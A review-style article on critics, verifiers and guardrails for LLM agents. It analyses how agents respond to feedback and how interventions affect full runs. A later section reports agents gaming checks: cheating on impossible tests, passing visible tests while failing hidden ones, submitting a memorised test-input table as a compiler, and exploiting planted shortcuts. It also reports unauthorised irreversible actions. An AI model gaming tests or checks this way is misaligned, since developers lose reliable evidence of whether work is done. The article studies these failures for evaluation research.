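Lee and Choi conclude that small agents often can't turn a written criticism into a different action. The two failure rates are weak evidence for this, because agents get stuck mostly on hard tasks. Their own method raises the success rate, but the tasks where it intervenes fail at a similar rate. In one analysis, it replaced an action to break a loop in 174 tasks, and 148 of these (85%) still failed.

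The Verifier was also a poor critic. The agent failed 112 of the tasks in which the Verifier checked its claim to be done, and the Verifier had accepted the claim in 95 of them. Even an agent that responds well to correction can't gain much from a critic that misses most failures.

The repeated actions are better evidence because they show the agent's immediate response. But some of the Verifier's rejections may have been wrong, and if the task was finished, the agent was right to say "done" again. Some of the feedback was also useless. When the agent kept failing to turn on a switch, the Loop Breaker just repeated the instruction without suggesting another way to do it. Because the same small model was both critic and agent, the experiment can't show which of them was the limit.

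### Choosing among the agent's own actions

Lee and Choi's alternative, CANDID, relies less on the agent following advice. They noticed that a stuck agent can often produce a better action when sampled several times. For example, one agent kept pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard, while another sample from the same model typed the web address directly.

CANDID intervenes in two situations. When a simple rule finds that the agent is repeating itself, and the model confirms that it is making no progress, the software:

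1. asks the model for four possible next actions;
2. removes invalid actions, duplicates, claims to be done and anything that matches the loop;
3. has the model choose from what is left, or keeps the original action if nothing is left.

When the agent declares the task done, the software samples four more actions and lets the agent stop only if every valid one is also "done".

The method needs the four sampled actions to vary. In repetitive situations, all four differed in 47.7% of cases and were identical in 8.4%. They mostly varied in details such as where to click, and in 84% of cases all four were the same type of action.

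The table shows average success rates on OSWorld over five runs of the benchmark.

| Agent | Step limit | Alone | With CANDID | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 50 | 35.3% | 38.8% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 100 | 35.4% | 39.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 32.8% | 34.8% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 33.4% | 35.4% | 2.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 50 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 3.8 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 100 | 26.1% | 30.6% | 4.5 |

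The gains are small but consistent, at two to six times the standard error across runs. Written feedback helped Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B less under the 50-step limit. The Loop Breaker raised its success rate to 37.0%, the Verifier lowered it to 34.2%, and the two together gave 35.8%. A third kind of feedback, the model's own comments on its progress after every step, lowered the success rate to 33.3% in a single run.

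The comparison with the Loop Breaker is less clean than it looks. CANDID also tells the model what to avoid and what to try when it asks for alternatives to a loop. The main difference is that the software then removes repeated actions, whereas the Loop Breaker leaves the agent free to ignore the advice. (CANDID's rule for detecting loops is different too.)

The check on "done" is a purer case because it involves no written criticism. OpenCUA-7B used only this part of CANDID and had some of the largest gains. With the 100-step limit, its success rate rose from 26.1% to 30.6% when all samples had to agree, but only to 27.2% with a majority vote.

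The check helps even though it is inaccurate. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, it let the agent stop in 101 of the 137 failed tasks where it was active. The Verifier did only slightly worse, letting the agent stop in 95 of 112, so most of the check's advantage probably comes from how the software handles a rejection.

Timing still matters. When Lee and Choi had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B choose among sampled actions at every step, its success rate fell to 23.5%, from 35.3% when it acted alone. Agents more often ran out of steps. An intervention that works at the right moments can therefore do serious harm at other times, which supports the researchers who want more accurate critics.

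### One detector, two messages

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested the effect of the message more directly in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. Their critic looks for tool calls containing details the user never gave. In the order-cancellation example, an agent might enter "no longer needed" as the reason even though the customer hasn't given one.

The Latent Critic is a small add-on to the agent's own language model. It reads the model's internal activity while the model writes a tool call, then reports that the call is fine, that the tool is wrong, or that a named detail has no basis in the conversation. With Qwen3-4B, it detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.966 and named exactly the right ones more than 80% of the time.

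The researchers then used the critic to block bad calls in 500 simulated conversations. In one version, the system told the agent only that it had blocked the call because of a hallucination. In the other, the system also named the invented detail.

| | No critic | Block without details | Block naming the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent corrected itself after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Correct calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
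| Required details the agent supplied correctly | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Whole task succeeded | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

Both versions used the same detector, so its AUROC can't explain the difference. With the vaguer message, agents often kept guessing, either changing a different detail or inventing a new value for the same one. The message even affected the false alarm rate, probably because agents reached different situations after the first block.

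This result is evidence that both the critic and the agent limit recovery. The agent recovered much more often when the critic told it what was wrong, so its response depends partly on the quality of the diagnosis. But even with the more specific message, it failed to recover 63% of the time. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh think agents need training in how to recover. The effect on complete tasks is less certain than the effect on recovery. The more specific message raised the success rate by only 1.8 points over the less specific one, which is within the margin of error, although its gain of 5.7 points over having no critic is more convincing.

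On 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools, naming the detail raised the recovery rate from 20.0% to 29.3%, but the agent completed only about 2% of the tasks with any version. A good correction at one step has little effect on the outcome if the agent can't do the rest of the task.

### Right and wrong diagnoses

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond to a wrong diagnosis. Its guardrail checks a household robot's planned actions for physical dangers. It takes a picture and a proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, the type of risk and the hazard that causes it. In one task, the robot is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it, and should move the blender first.

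The researchers selected the risky step from tasks in a household simulator and gave three language model agents the outputs of several guardrails. They then checked whether each agent's next action matched a human-written solution.

| Diagnosis | Next action matched the human solution |
|---|---|
| Risk type and hazard both right | 90.4% |
| Only the risk type wrong | 78.5% |
| Only the hazard wrong | 58.6% |
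| Both wrong | 28.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that agents can use a correction if it is right. But when the guardrails flagged a step, they named the right hazard only 7–36% of the time, depending on the model.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign correct diagnoses to scenes. Some hazards are easy to see, and an agent may handle them correctly whatever the guardrail tells it. The difference between 90.4% and 28.4% therefore partly reflects how difficult the scenes were. The researchers also don't report how often the agents would have chosen the right action without a diagnosis.

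The measure also favours good diagnoses, since a message such as "there is an electric blender in the sink" almost gives away the solution. The test ends after one action, so it can't show whether the robot finishes its task.

### Corrections backed by a check

A critic that runs a test or finds a counterexample can give the agent more than an opinion. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a critic from several copies of a language model with different jobs. Some work out what the task requires, others run programs or inspect files to check it, and others review the evidence. Fixed rules turn the results into a verdict. A claim the critic can't check doesn't count as verified.

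The researchers first tested the critic offline on recorded runs of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs, the critic picked a successful run 30 times. The same language model picked one 24 times when it only read and scored the records. The scoring rule somewhat favours the critic, because a tie at the top counts as a success if any tied run succeeded, and ties are more likely with the critic's five main verdicts than with numerical scores.

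They then connected the critic to a working agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent submits claims as it works, and the critic reports a counterexample to any it can refute. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, an agent that tries to stop without a verified answer has to continue, up to three times. On the third benchmark, CyberGym, the agent must produce an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version. The p-values below come from applying the exact test used earlier for Vasudev and colleagues' results to the published counts.

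| Benchmark | Solved alone | Solved with critic | Rescued | Disrupted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 8 | 11 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (87 tasks) | 63 | 73 | 16 of 24 | 6 of 63 | 0.05 |
| CyberGym (50 tasks) | 37 | 45 | 11 of 13 | 3 of 37 | 0.06 |

No benchmark is conclusive by itself, but all three had more rescues than disruptions. Because the benchmarks consist of different tasks, their counts can fairly be added, giving 30 rescues and 9 disruptions (p-value about 0.001). This critic rescued a far larger share of failures than Vasudev and colleagues' critic did with Qwen-3-8B, and disrupted a smaller share of successes.

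On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer was wrong by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for its numerical calculations to reveal. The critic refuted the answer with a mathematical argument, and the agent then corrected it. A warning that the answer was probably wrong would have helped the agent little, because its calculations seemed to confirm the answer.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checks. With the critic, runs took about ten times as long, and the agent had to keep working when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent made to retry three times without feedback might also have solved more tasks. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition and had no comparison group given the same amount of computing.

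### When a valid test isn't enough

In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a test result doesn't always help a coding agent. When a user reports a bug, a developer can write a test that fails because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. The agent in the study normally writes its own tests of this kind, but the researchers gave it tests from each of three specialised generators instead. Using GPT-5.4, the agent fixed 74 of 100 bugs with its own tests and 71, 71 and 73 with the generated ones.

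Some of the generated tests were wrong because they failed even after a correct repair. But valid tests hardly helped either. On the bugs where a generator produced a valid test, the agent fixed between one fewer and two more than with its own tests.

In one case, the Django web framework displayed Chinese characters as codes on two kinds of page, but the generated test checked only one. The agent fixed that page, saw the test pass and submitted its work with the other page still broken. The feedback was correct but incomplete, and the agent did what the test required, so neither a false alarm nor an inability to use feedback explains the failure.

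Guo and colleagues' system, SWE-Doctor, writes a separate test for each requirement in the bug report and runs the tests in a debugger. It records where the fault seems to be, how the failure spreads through the code and what values the program held at the time. The coding agent receives these diagnoses before it starts writing the repair, so SWE-Doctor doesn't interrupt a run, but the results still show what kind of information an agent can use.

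Across five language models, SWE-Doctor raised the average success rate from 73.7% to 75.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.5% to 59.4% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. To see which part mattered, the researchers removed the diagnoses in a trial on 50 SWE-bench Pro bugs with the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini:

| Generated test | Agent with its own tests | With several tests | With tests and diagnoses |
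|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 53.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Still fails after a correct repair | 40.6% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The second row suggests that even a faulty test can be useful if someone examines why it fails. But the percentages imply that the diagnoses led to only four more repairs, too few to establish this firmly. The benefit of the whole system is better supported. Over five runs on 50 bugs, it fixed 54.0% on average, against 42.4% for the agent with its own tests, and the results varied by about two points between runs.

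### Comparing the studies

The next table leaves out the household robots, because Choi and colleagues didn't measure complete tasks.

| What the agent receives | Agent and tasks | Success alone | New evidence from a check | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or rollback based on a failure score | Three agents, HotpotQA | 57–70% | No | −29.3 to 0.0 |
| Comments from its own model | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, OSWorld | 35% | No | −2.0 to +1.7 |
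| Choice among its own actions (CANDID) | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, OSWorld | 35% | No | +3.5 |
| Block without details | Qwen3-4B, tool calls | 16% | No | +3.9 |
| Block naming the invented detail | Qwen3-4B, tool calls | 16% | No | +5.7 |
| One generated test to pass | GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Verified | 74% | Yes | −3 to −1 |
| Diagnoses from several tests | Five models, SWE-bench Pro | 51% on average | Yes | +8.9 on average |
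| Counterexamples from checks | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 72% | Yes | +11.5 |

The agent's success rate without a critic doesn't explain which agents a critic helped. Vasudev and colleagues' agents solved 57–70% of their tasks alone and did the same or worse with a critic. GPT-5.6 Luna improved a lot with one, even though it started at 72% and so had fewer failures to rescue.

The two largest gains came with new evidence, but also with fairly strong agents and more compute, so the table can't show which of these made the difference. New evidence isn't always enough, since a single test didn't help.

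Guo and colleagues tested SWE-Doctor with several models, so their results partly show whether an agent's strength affects how much it gains from feedback. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 improved from 55.1% to 65.4%, and the weaker GPT-5.4-mini improved almost as much, from 44.9% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate without SWE-Doctor, 57.9%, but gained only one point. Stronger agents didn't consistently benefit more from the diagnoses. However, each model wrote its own tests and diagnoses, so the quality of the feedback changed along with the agent.

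Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. With the same agent, naming the invented detail worked better than blocking without explanation, removing repeated actions worked better than advising against them, and adding diagnoses to test results seemed to help. None of these improvements required better detection of failures. This suggests that when a critic only signals that a run is going badly, the limit is more likely to be the agent's response than the critic's accuracy, and raising the critic's AUROC would probably achieve little.

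Agents can often use a correction when it is specific and right. In those cases the critic's accuracy matters, because it has to diagnose the error correctly. Very small agents may be an exception. For them, having the software rule out bad actions looks more promising than better explanations.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varied the critic's accuracy and the content of its feedback independently. A developer could do this by branching one fixed agent's runs from saved states and testing every combination of two kinds of alarm and two kinds of message. The alarms would come from either a real critic or a perfect one, which fires only when the agent would fail if left alone. The message would be either a bare warning, such as "this run is likely to fail", or a correct diagnosis, such as "the customer has not given a reason" for the cancellation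 agent.

Suppose the agent solves 50 of 100 tasks alone. With invented numbers, the two explanations, and the possibility that the agent can't use corrections at all, predict different results:

| If the limit is … | Real critic, warning | Perfect critic, warning | Real critic, diagnosis | Perfect critic, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting failures | 46 | 60 | 48 | 62 |
| What the message tells the agent | 46 | 51 | 57 | 62 |
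| The agent's ability to use any correction | 46 | 50 | 46 | 50 |

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that perfect intervention would add 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotpotQA, which suggests what values the second column might contain for a simple rollback.

The diagnoses would have to be correct by design. To identify which detail the agent invented, the developer could use tasks in which software tracks what the customer has said, as Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did. When the critic raises a false alarm, there is no fault to name, so the agent should receive whatever mistaken diagnosis the real critic would have given. Otherwise, the experiment would make diagnoses look safer than they are.

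Testing three more messages would answer questions that existing studies leave open. Giving a wrong diagnosis in randomly chosen copies of the same state would measure the effect that Choi and colleagues could only observe across different scenes. Adding a test result to a diagnosis would show whether evidence makes a specific message more effective. Telling the agent only to keep working, with the same extra time, would show how much of a gain like the one Sun and colleagues reported comes from additional effort. Repeating the experiment with a stronger agent would test whether the limit changes as agents improve.

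## Failures that appear only over a whole run

A critic that stays switched on may correct an agent many times in one run, and each correction changes the situation the next one addresses. Experiments on single corrections can't show the effect of repeated corrections. They also miss harm that appears later, such as an unauthorised cancellation in a run counted as a success, or an unsolved task that the critic accepts.

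### Overriding the agent at every turn

The most detailed study of repeated intervention is *Agents' Last Doubt*, from October 2026. It tests SURE-Act, a controller for agents on ToolSandbox's simulated phone. At each turn, the controller chooses whether the agent will ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. The agent, a Qwen3 model, then writes the question or tool call.

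To get training data, the researchers saved the state at 1,036 decision points from 82 families of related tasks. From each state they forced every permitted kind of action for one turn, then let the normal agent finish the run. This gave 3,115 outcomes, each with a utility of

y = s − c − r,

where s is task success, c is the cost of the interaction, and r is 1 if the agent made a critical error, meaning an irreversible change without the required authorisation.

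The controller is a small language model that predicts s, c and r for each kind of action and picks the action with the highest predicted utility. The researchers trained one version only to predict these three numbers and another with an added penalty for ranking two actions from the same state in the wrong order. On branches from task families left out of training, the second version's choices had an average utility 0.0309 higher than the first's.

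The researchers then let the controller intervene in complete runs of Qwen3-8B. They tested it with and without a stopping rule, under which the controller hands the rest of the run back to the agent once it has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. (It doesn't execute the third proposal.)

| Controller | Decisions overridden | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Active throughout the run | 93% | −0.0707 |
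| With the stopping rule | 23% | +0.0344 |

The score runs from 0 to 1. On 89 task families not used in development, the controller without the stopping rule lowered the score even more, by 0.19 with the same agent and by 0.16 with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The offline comparison could not have revealed this, because each label covers a single forced action, after which the normal agent takes over. When the controller overrides 93% of decisions, another override follows almost every action, so hardly any run resembles that case.

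### How small errors add up

One-turn labels alone do not explain the loss, though. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard theorem about a critic that predicts exactly how well the normal agent would do after each possible action. If the critic always picks the best action, the result is never worse than the normal agent's, even if the critic chooses at every step.

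The theorem fails when the values contain errors, and a short calculation shows how the errors add up. Let V(s) be the normal agent's chance of success from state s, and Q(s, a) its chance if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If a critic chooses the actions in a run that starts in state s₀ and ends after step T with outcome Y, then

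E[Y] − V(s₀) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_T, a_T)].

This holds because Q(s₀, a₀) is the average of V(s₁), Q(s₁, a₁) is the average of V(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except the final outcome and the starting value. If each override lowers the chance of success by one percentage point on average, a single override does little harm, but 15 overrides lower it by 15 points.

Many of SURE-Act's labels were wrong. When the researchers repeated the labelling with only the random seed changed, the action labelled best changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Such changes were rare in Zhang and colleagues' branching experiments on other benchmarks. A controller trained on one run per action often learns to prefer an action that did well only by luck.

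The ranking penalty adds its own bias by training the controller to prefer whichever action wins more often, even if that action is worse on average. In the researchers' example, one action is better than the alternative by 0.9 in 11% of runs and worse by 0.1 in the other 89%. Its average advantage is 0.11 × 0.9 − 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the penalty favors the alternative.

The theorem also assumes that the critic can always choose the action the agent would have taken on its own. SURE-Act's controller had to pick one of its four kinds of action and could never leave a turn to the agent.

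Labels can also be wrong because a branch ends too early. On τ²-Bench, the researchers cut off each branch after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark gives zero to any run that neither the agent nor the customer has ended. The only action that could score above zero was therefore handing the customer over to a human, which ends the run immediately. The trained controllers chose the handover at all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers traced this to the labels and drew no conclusion about the controllers.

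### How often the controller should intervene

The researchers fixed the stopping threshold at three identical proposals before the live runs. Later they tried values from two to five in a separate set of runs.

| Threshold | Overridden, development tasks | Change in score | Overridden, unseen families | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.0376 | 10% | +0.0355 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.0358 | 20% | +0.0225 |
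| 4 | 31% | +0.0353 | 32% | +0.0044 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.0119 | 42% | −0.0072 |

The score changed by less than 0.001 on both sets when the researchers compared the agent with a second run of itself. With a threshold of one, control would return to the agent before the first override, which is the same as having no critic. So the best setting was the one closest to no intervention.

With a low threshold, the controller acts only at the start of a run. Vasudev and colleagues found that early interventions did the most harm, because they led agents to abandon correct first answers. Phone tasks usually need several actions, so early interventions are less likely to cause this harm there.

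It is unclear whether the controller's choices matter when it intervenes rarely. The researchers compared it with a fixed schedule that intervened about as often but always forced the same kind of action. The controller scored 0.0197 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.0043 to 0.0437. When they repeated the experiment, the difference was 0.0136, and the interval again included zero. These results are consistent with either a small benefit from choosing well or no benefit.

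The gain of +0.0344 over the plain agent is also uncertain. The 22 test sets behind it all draw on the same 82 task families. When the researchers weighted each family equally and resampled families, the gain was 0.0296, with an interval from −0.0189 to 0.0804. Under the same weighting, the harm from constant intervention grew from 0.0707 to 0.1845. Two decision rules adapted from other studies overrode every decision and scored about 0.15 and 0.14 below SURE-Act. Those differences remained clear after resampling families.

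A developer can detect this failure only by running complete tasks with the critic at several intervention rates and reporting each rate next to its score. An offline score would be the same for every row of the table above, since all the rows use the same controller.

### Higher scores with more critical errors

With the stopping rule, SURE-Act raised ToolSandbox's overall score while critical errors became more frequent. That score measures how far the agent got through a task's milestones, but it drops to zero if the agent made a critical error, a rule that seems designed to prevent a gain from hiding harm. On the development tasks, the milestone score rose by 0.056 and the critical-error rate by 0.022. On the unseen families, the increases were 0.025 and 0.004.

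An increase of 0.022 is substantial because critical errors occurred in only about 3–5% of the training branches. Every controller that lowered the score also reduced critical errors compared with the agent alone, probably because an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to make an irreversible change.

A critic can raise both an agent's overall score and its rate of critical errors. As an invented example, suppose the cancellation agent makes a critical error in 4 of 100 runs, each scored 0, and averages 0.60 on the other 96, for an overall score of 0.576. With a critic, it makes a critical error in 6 runs but averages 0.66 on the other 94, for an overall score of 0.620. The developer sees a higher score even though unauthorised cancellations at the shop have risen by 50%.

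Retries can have a similar effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines tool calls that return an error even though the action may have gone through. An agent that tries again may record the same invoice twice. In one comparison, an agent that retried without checking completed about 58% of its tasks. An agent that checked whether the action had already happened, but didn't retry, completed about 80%. An agent that checked first and retried only if necessary completed about 72%, and its duplicate-action rate was about 28%. A developer who compared checking and retrying only with plain retrying would see a gain of 14 points and might not look for the duplicates.

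Developers therefore need to count irreversible, duplicate and unauthorised actions in every run, including the successful ones. They also need to count tasks that an agent abandons after an action is blocked.

### Better-looking steps and fewer repairs

A critic can also fail by rewarding steps that look like progress. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) built a step-level critic for coding agents. They gave each recorded step a reward based on hand-written signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file, changing the right file, passing tests and avoiding repetition. They then trained a model on more than 15,000 of these steps to predict the reward. In live runs, the model scored several candidate actions at each step and the agent took the highest-scoring one.

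They tested it with the agent model GPT-5-mini on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| | Issues resolved | Average steps | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 57% | 15.2 | $0.029 |
| Agent with critic | 51% | 12.2 | $0.053 |

The agent took fewer steps but resolved fewer issues, and the cost per resolved issue roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 cents. Dihan and Khan think the critic favoured steps that looked good locally but led to incomplete repairs.

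The drop of six points could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 8. A paired test would be more precise, but it needs the numbers of rescued and disrupted tasks, which the paper doesn't report. If the critic disrupted six tasks and rescued none, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.03. With seven disruptions and one rescue, it would be 0.07. The experiment is weaker evidence that this critic does harm than that shorter runs aren't necessarily better.

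The average reward was 0.489 on resolved tasks and 0.482 on unresolved ones, so even a model that predicted the reward perfectly would have given the agent little information about whether a repair would work. Testing how well the critic predicts rewards would miss this problem, but comparing rewards with final outcomes on recorded runs could reveal it before any live test.

Bhandari and colleagues found that choosing among candidate actions can both shorten runs and raise success. In their experiment on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, a strong language model chose among four or eight candidate actions at every turn.

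| Agent | Candidates per turn | Tasks solved | Wrong solutions submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% |

Runs were about 40% shorter with four candidates and about 50% shorter with eight. The model choosing the actions was more capable than the agent and judged each action against the task itself, whereas Dihan and Khan's critic predicted a hand-written reward. The gains required about four to nine times as many output tokens.

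The number of steps is a poor guide, as the last column shows. Both agents took far fewer steps, but for different reasons. The critic reduced wrong submissions for Qwen3.6-35B but hardly changed them for K2-Horizon-375B, where most of the gain came from fewer runs exceeding the model's context limit or ending in an agent error.

Steps can also improve in runs that still fail. A language model judge checked the runs for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, such as repeating a failed command. It found an average of 6.8 in Qwen3.6-35B's failed runs, down from 8.9. With unfamiliar tools, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's critic raised the precision of the details in the agent's tool calls from 52.5% to 66.8%, but the agent still completed hardly any tasks. Both changes would count as progress in a step-level score, so the results need to include how each run ended as well as how its steps scored.

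### States missing from the training data

An intervention can take an agent somewhere that the critic's training data doesn't cover. The argument is older than language-model agents and comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that a small error rate on the expert's recordings can lead to a large loss in use. Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and one mistake may leave it lost for the rest of the run. The expected number of lost steps is then at most about

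ε·T(T + 1)/2.

With a 1% error rate, the loss is 2.1 steps in a run of 20 and 8.2 in a run of 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss. A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the system acts for itself, an expert labels the states it reaches, and those labels become new training data.

A critic's intervention can itself move the agent into a state unfamiliar to the critic. After the first intervention by Vasudev and colleagues' critic, for example, the agent's context might contain a warning, or the agent might be retrying after a rollback. The critic then had to judge the next step without having trained on such situations. Bhandari and colleagues' mathematical condition for improvement likewise concerns the states the agent reaches with the critic on, where the chosen actions must have a non-negative average advantage.

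The evidence for language-model agents is mostly indirect. SURE-Act's large losses fit this explanation, since most of its decisions came after earlier overrides, but they also fit noisy labels. The researchers did measure how the controller performed on unfamiliar tasks. On the development families, its AUROC was 0.64 for recognising when asking the user was the best action and 0.57 for recognising when a reversible change was best. On the 89 unseen families, it did no better than guessing for any of the four kinds of action, and its offline advantage over always choosing the best single kind of action fell from 0.0092 to zero.

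On those unseen families, the controller with the stopping rule still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.0216 on average. Its ranking there was no better than chance, so the gain, if real, probably did not come from good choices. This is another reason to doubt that the controller adds much to a fixed schedule.

A developer can reduce the mismatch by training the critic on runs in which it intervenes. Polezhaev and colleagues consider three ways of calling their adviser during a run: at one randomly chosen step within a set range, at any step with a fixed probability, or when the agent requests advice. They found that results with the first two depended on the range or probability used. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current agent's runs so that the critic is updated as the agent changes.

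A developer could test this directly by computing the critic's AUROC separately for steps before and after its first intervention. For the later steps, the developer would branch the run and see how it ends without further interventions. If the AUROC were 0.95 before the first intervention and 0.70 after it, the usual offline figure would apply only to the first part of the run.

### Passing the critic without solving the task

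When a critic can reject an agent's work and make it try again, every retry gives the critic another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the critic accepts a bad answer with probability α and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of m bad answers in a row is 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α at 5%, this is 40% after ten bad answers. The small desktop agents that answer a rejected "done" with another "done" give their critic many chances to make this error.

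*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of a wrong final answer when the agent may also produce a right one. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and b the chance that it is wrong and accepted. If the agent retries until the critic accepts, the final answer is wrong with probability b/(a + b).

The same critic can be reliable on easy tasks and unreliable on hard ones. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 60% of the time, accepted correct answers make up 54% of all answers and accepted wrong answers make up 4%, so about 7% of accepted answers are wrong. If the agent is right only 5% of the time, those shares are 4.5% and 9.5%, so about 68% of accepted answers are wrong.

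What a critic controls determines which of its errors accumulate. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyses a search in which the critic decides when to give up on a path. False alarms are more dangerous there because a single one can cut off the only route to a solution, while a missed failure only adds more searching.

A developer also needs a realistic value for α. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested automatic checks for agents by planting defects in finished work. After they repaired the checks, none of 209 defects got through, which implies an error rate of at most 1.8%. When they then introduced new kinds of defect without changing the checks, 23.3% got through. Over five independent bad attempts, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be at most 9% at the first rate and 73% at the second.

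These calculations treat the agent's attempts as random, but an agent that reads the critic's feedback can also change its work to suit the critic. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured this with coding tasks whose tests an agent can't pass legitimately. Letting models resubmit after feedback raised their average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate on a set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. When models could instead flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though the effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. These are 2025 models, so current rates may differ.

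Newer agents still show large gaps between passing the visible tests and doing the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run tests of individual features. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43–48 points lower, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler.

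Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, but that overstates how much of it was deliberate, since an agent may build two features without trying to game the tests and still have them fail to work together. The result is the same for a developer who relies on the visible tests, whether or not the failure was deliberate.

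Agents often take shortcuts when they are available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two language model judges attributed the improvement in score to an illegitimate shortcut in 57% of runs. The rate ranged from 21% to 76% across agents. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. In a related result from Liu and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised its work for a judge, and the judge's score kept rising while the true quality fell.

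An agent may also spoil correct work to satisfy a mistaken critic. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models incorrect tests that they could not alter, and even the latest models it tested often changed their programs to fit them. But *CP-Agent* (2026) examined 19 cases in which one of its checks wrongly rejected a program and, by comparing runs with and without that check, found that none of the false alarms caused a failure. The agent had a second, independent way to test its program and could look for a real counterexample before changing anything. With only 19 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 15%.

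An offline score doesn't show whether an agent adapts to the critic, because the recorded agent wasn't responding to it. Evaluators can detect adaptation by grading the finished work with a second check whose results the agent never receives, and comparing the two verdicts after each retry. The second check must also be independent of the developer's adjustments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed 51.9% of the time.

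A developer with labelled runs of the whole loop can limit the risk of accepting wrong work. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) compare the critic's recent scores in a new run with its scores at the same round of past runs where the answer was wrong. They use this comparison to compute a number E that averages at most 1 when the new answer is wrong, so E can reach 100 for at most 1% of wrong answers. If the loop has ten rounds and accepts an answer only when E is at least 100, the total chance of accepting a wrong one is at most 10%. This limit holds however the agent adapts, because the past runs include the same adaptation.

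In its simplest form, the guarantee requires a lot of data. E can be at most one more than the number of past wrong answers at that round, so reaching a threshold of 100 requires at least 99 past wrong answers. Hegazy and colleagues use the past runs to set less demanding thresholds where the data allow. If the developer changes the agent, the critic or the feedback, the old runs no longer represent the new loop, and the developer has to collect and label new ones.

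## Do static tests of safety guardrails predict what happens in use?

A guardrail is a critic that blocks or redirects actions it judges unsafe. A developer may want one even if it lowers the agent's success rate, so the earlier break-even condition, which counts only solved tasks, isn't enough to decide whether to use it. Suppose a guardrail for the cancellation agent prevents 5 unauthorised cancellations in 100 runs but also keeps the agent from finishing 8 legitimate tasks. The guardrail is worthwhile if preventing one unauthorised cancellation is worth more to the shop than finishing 1.6 legitimate tasks.

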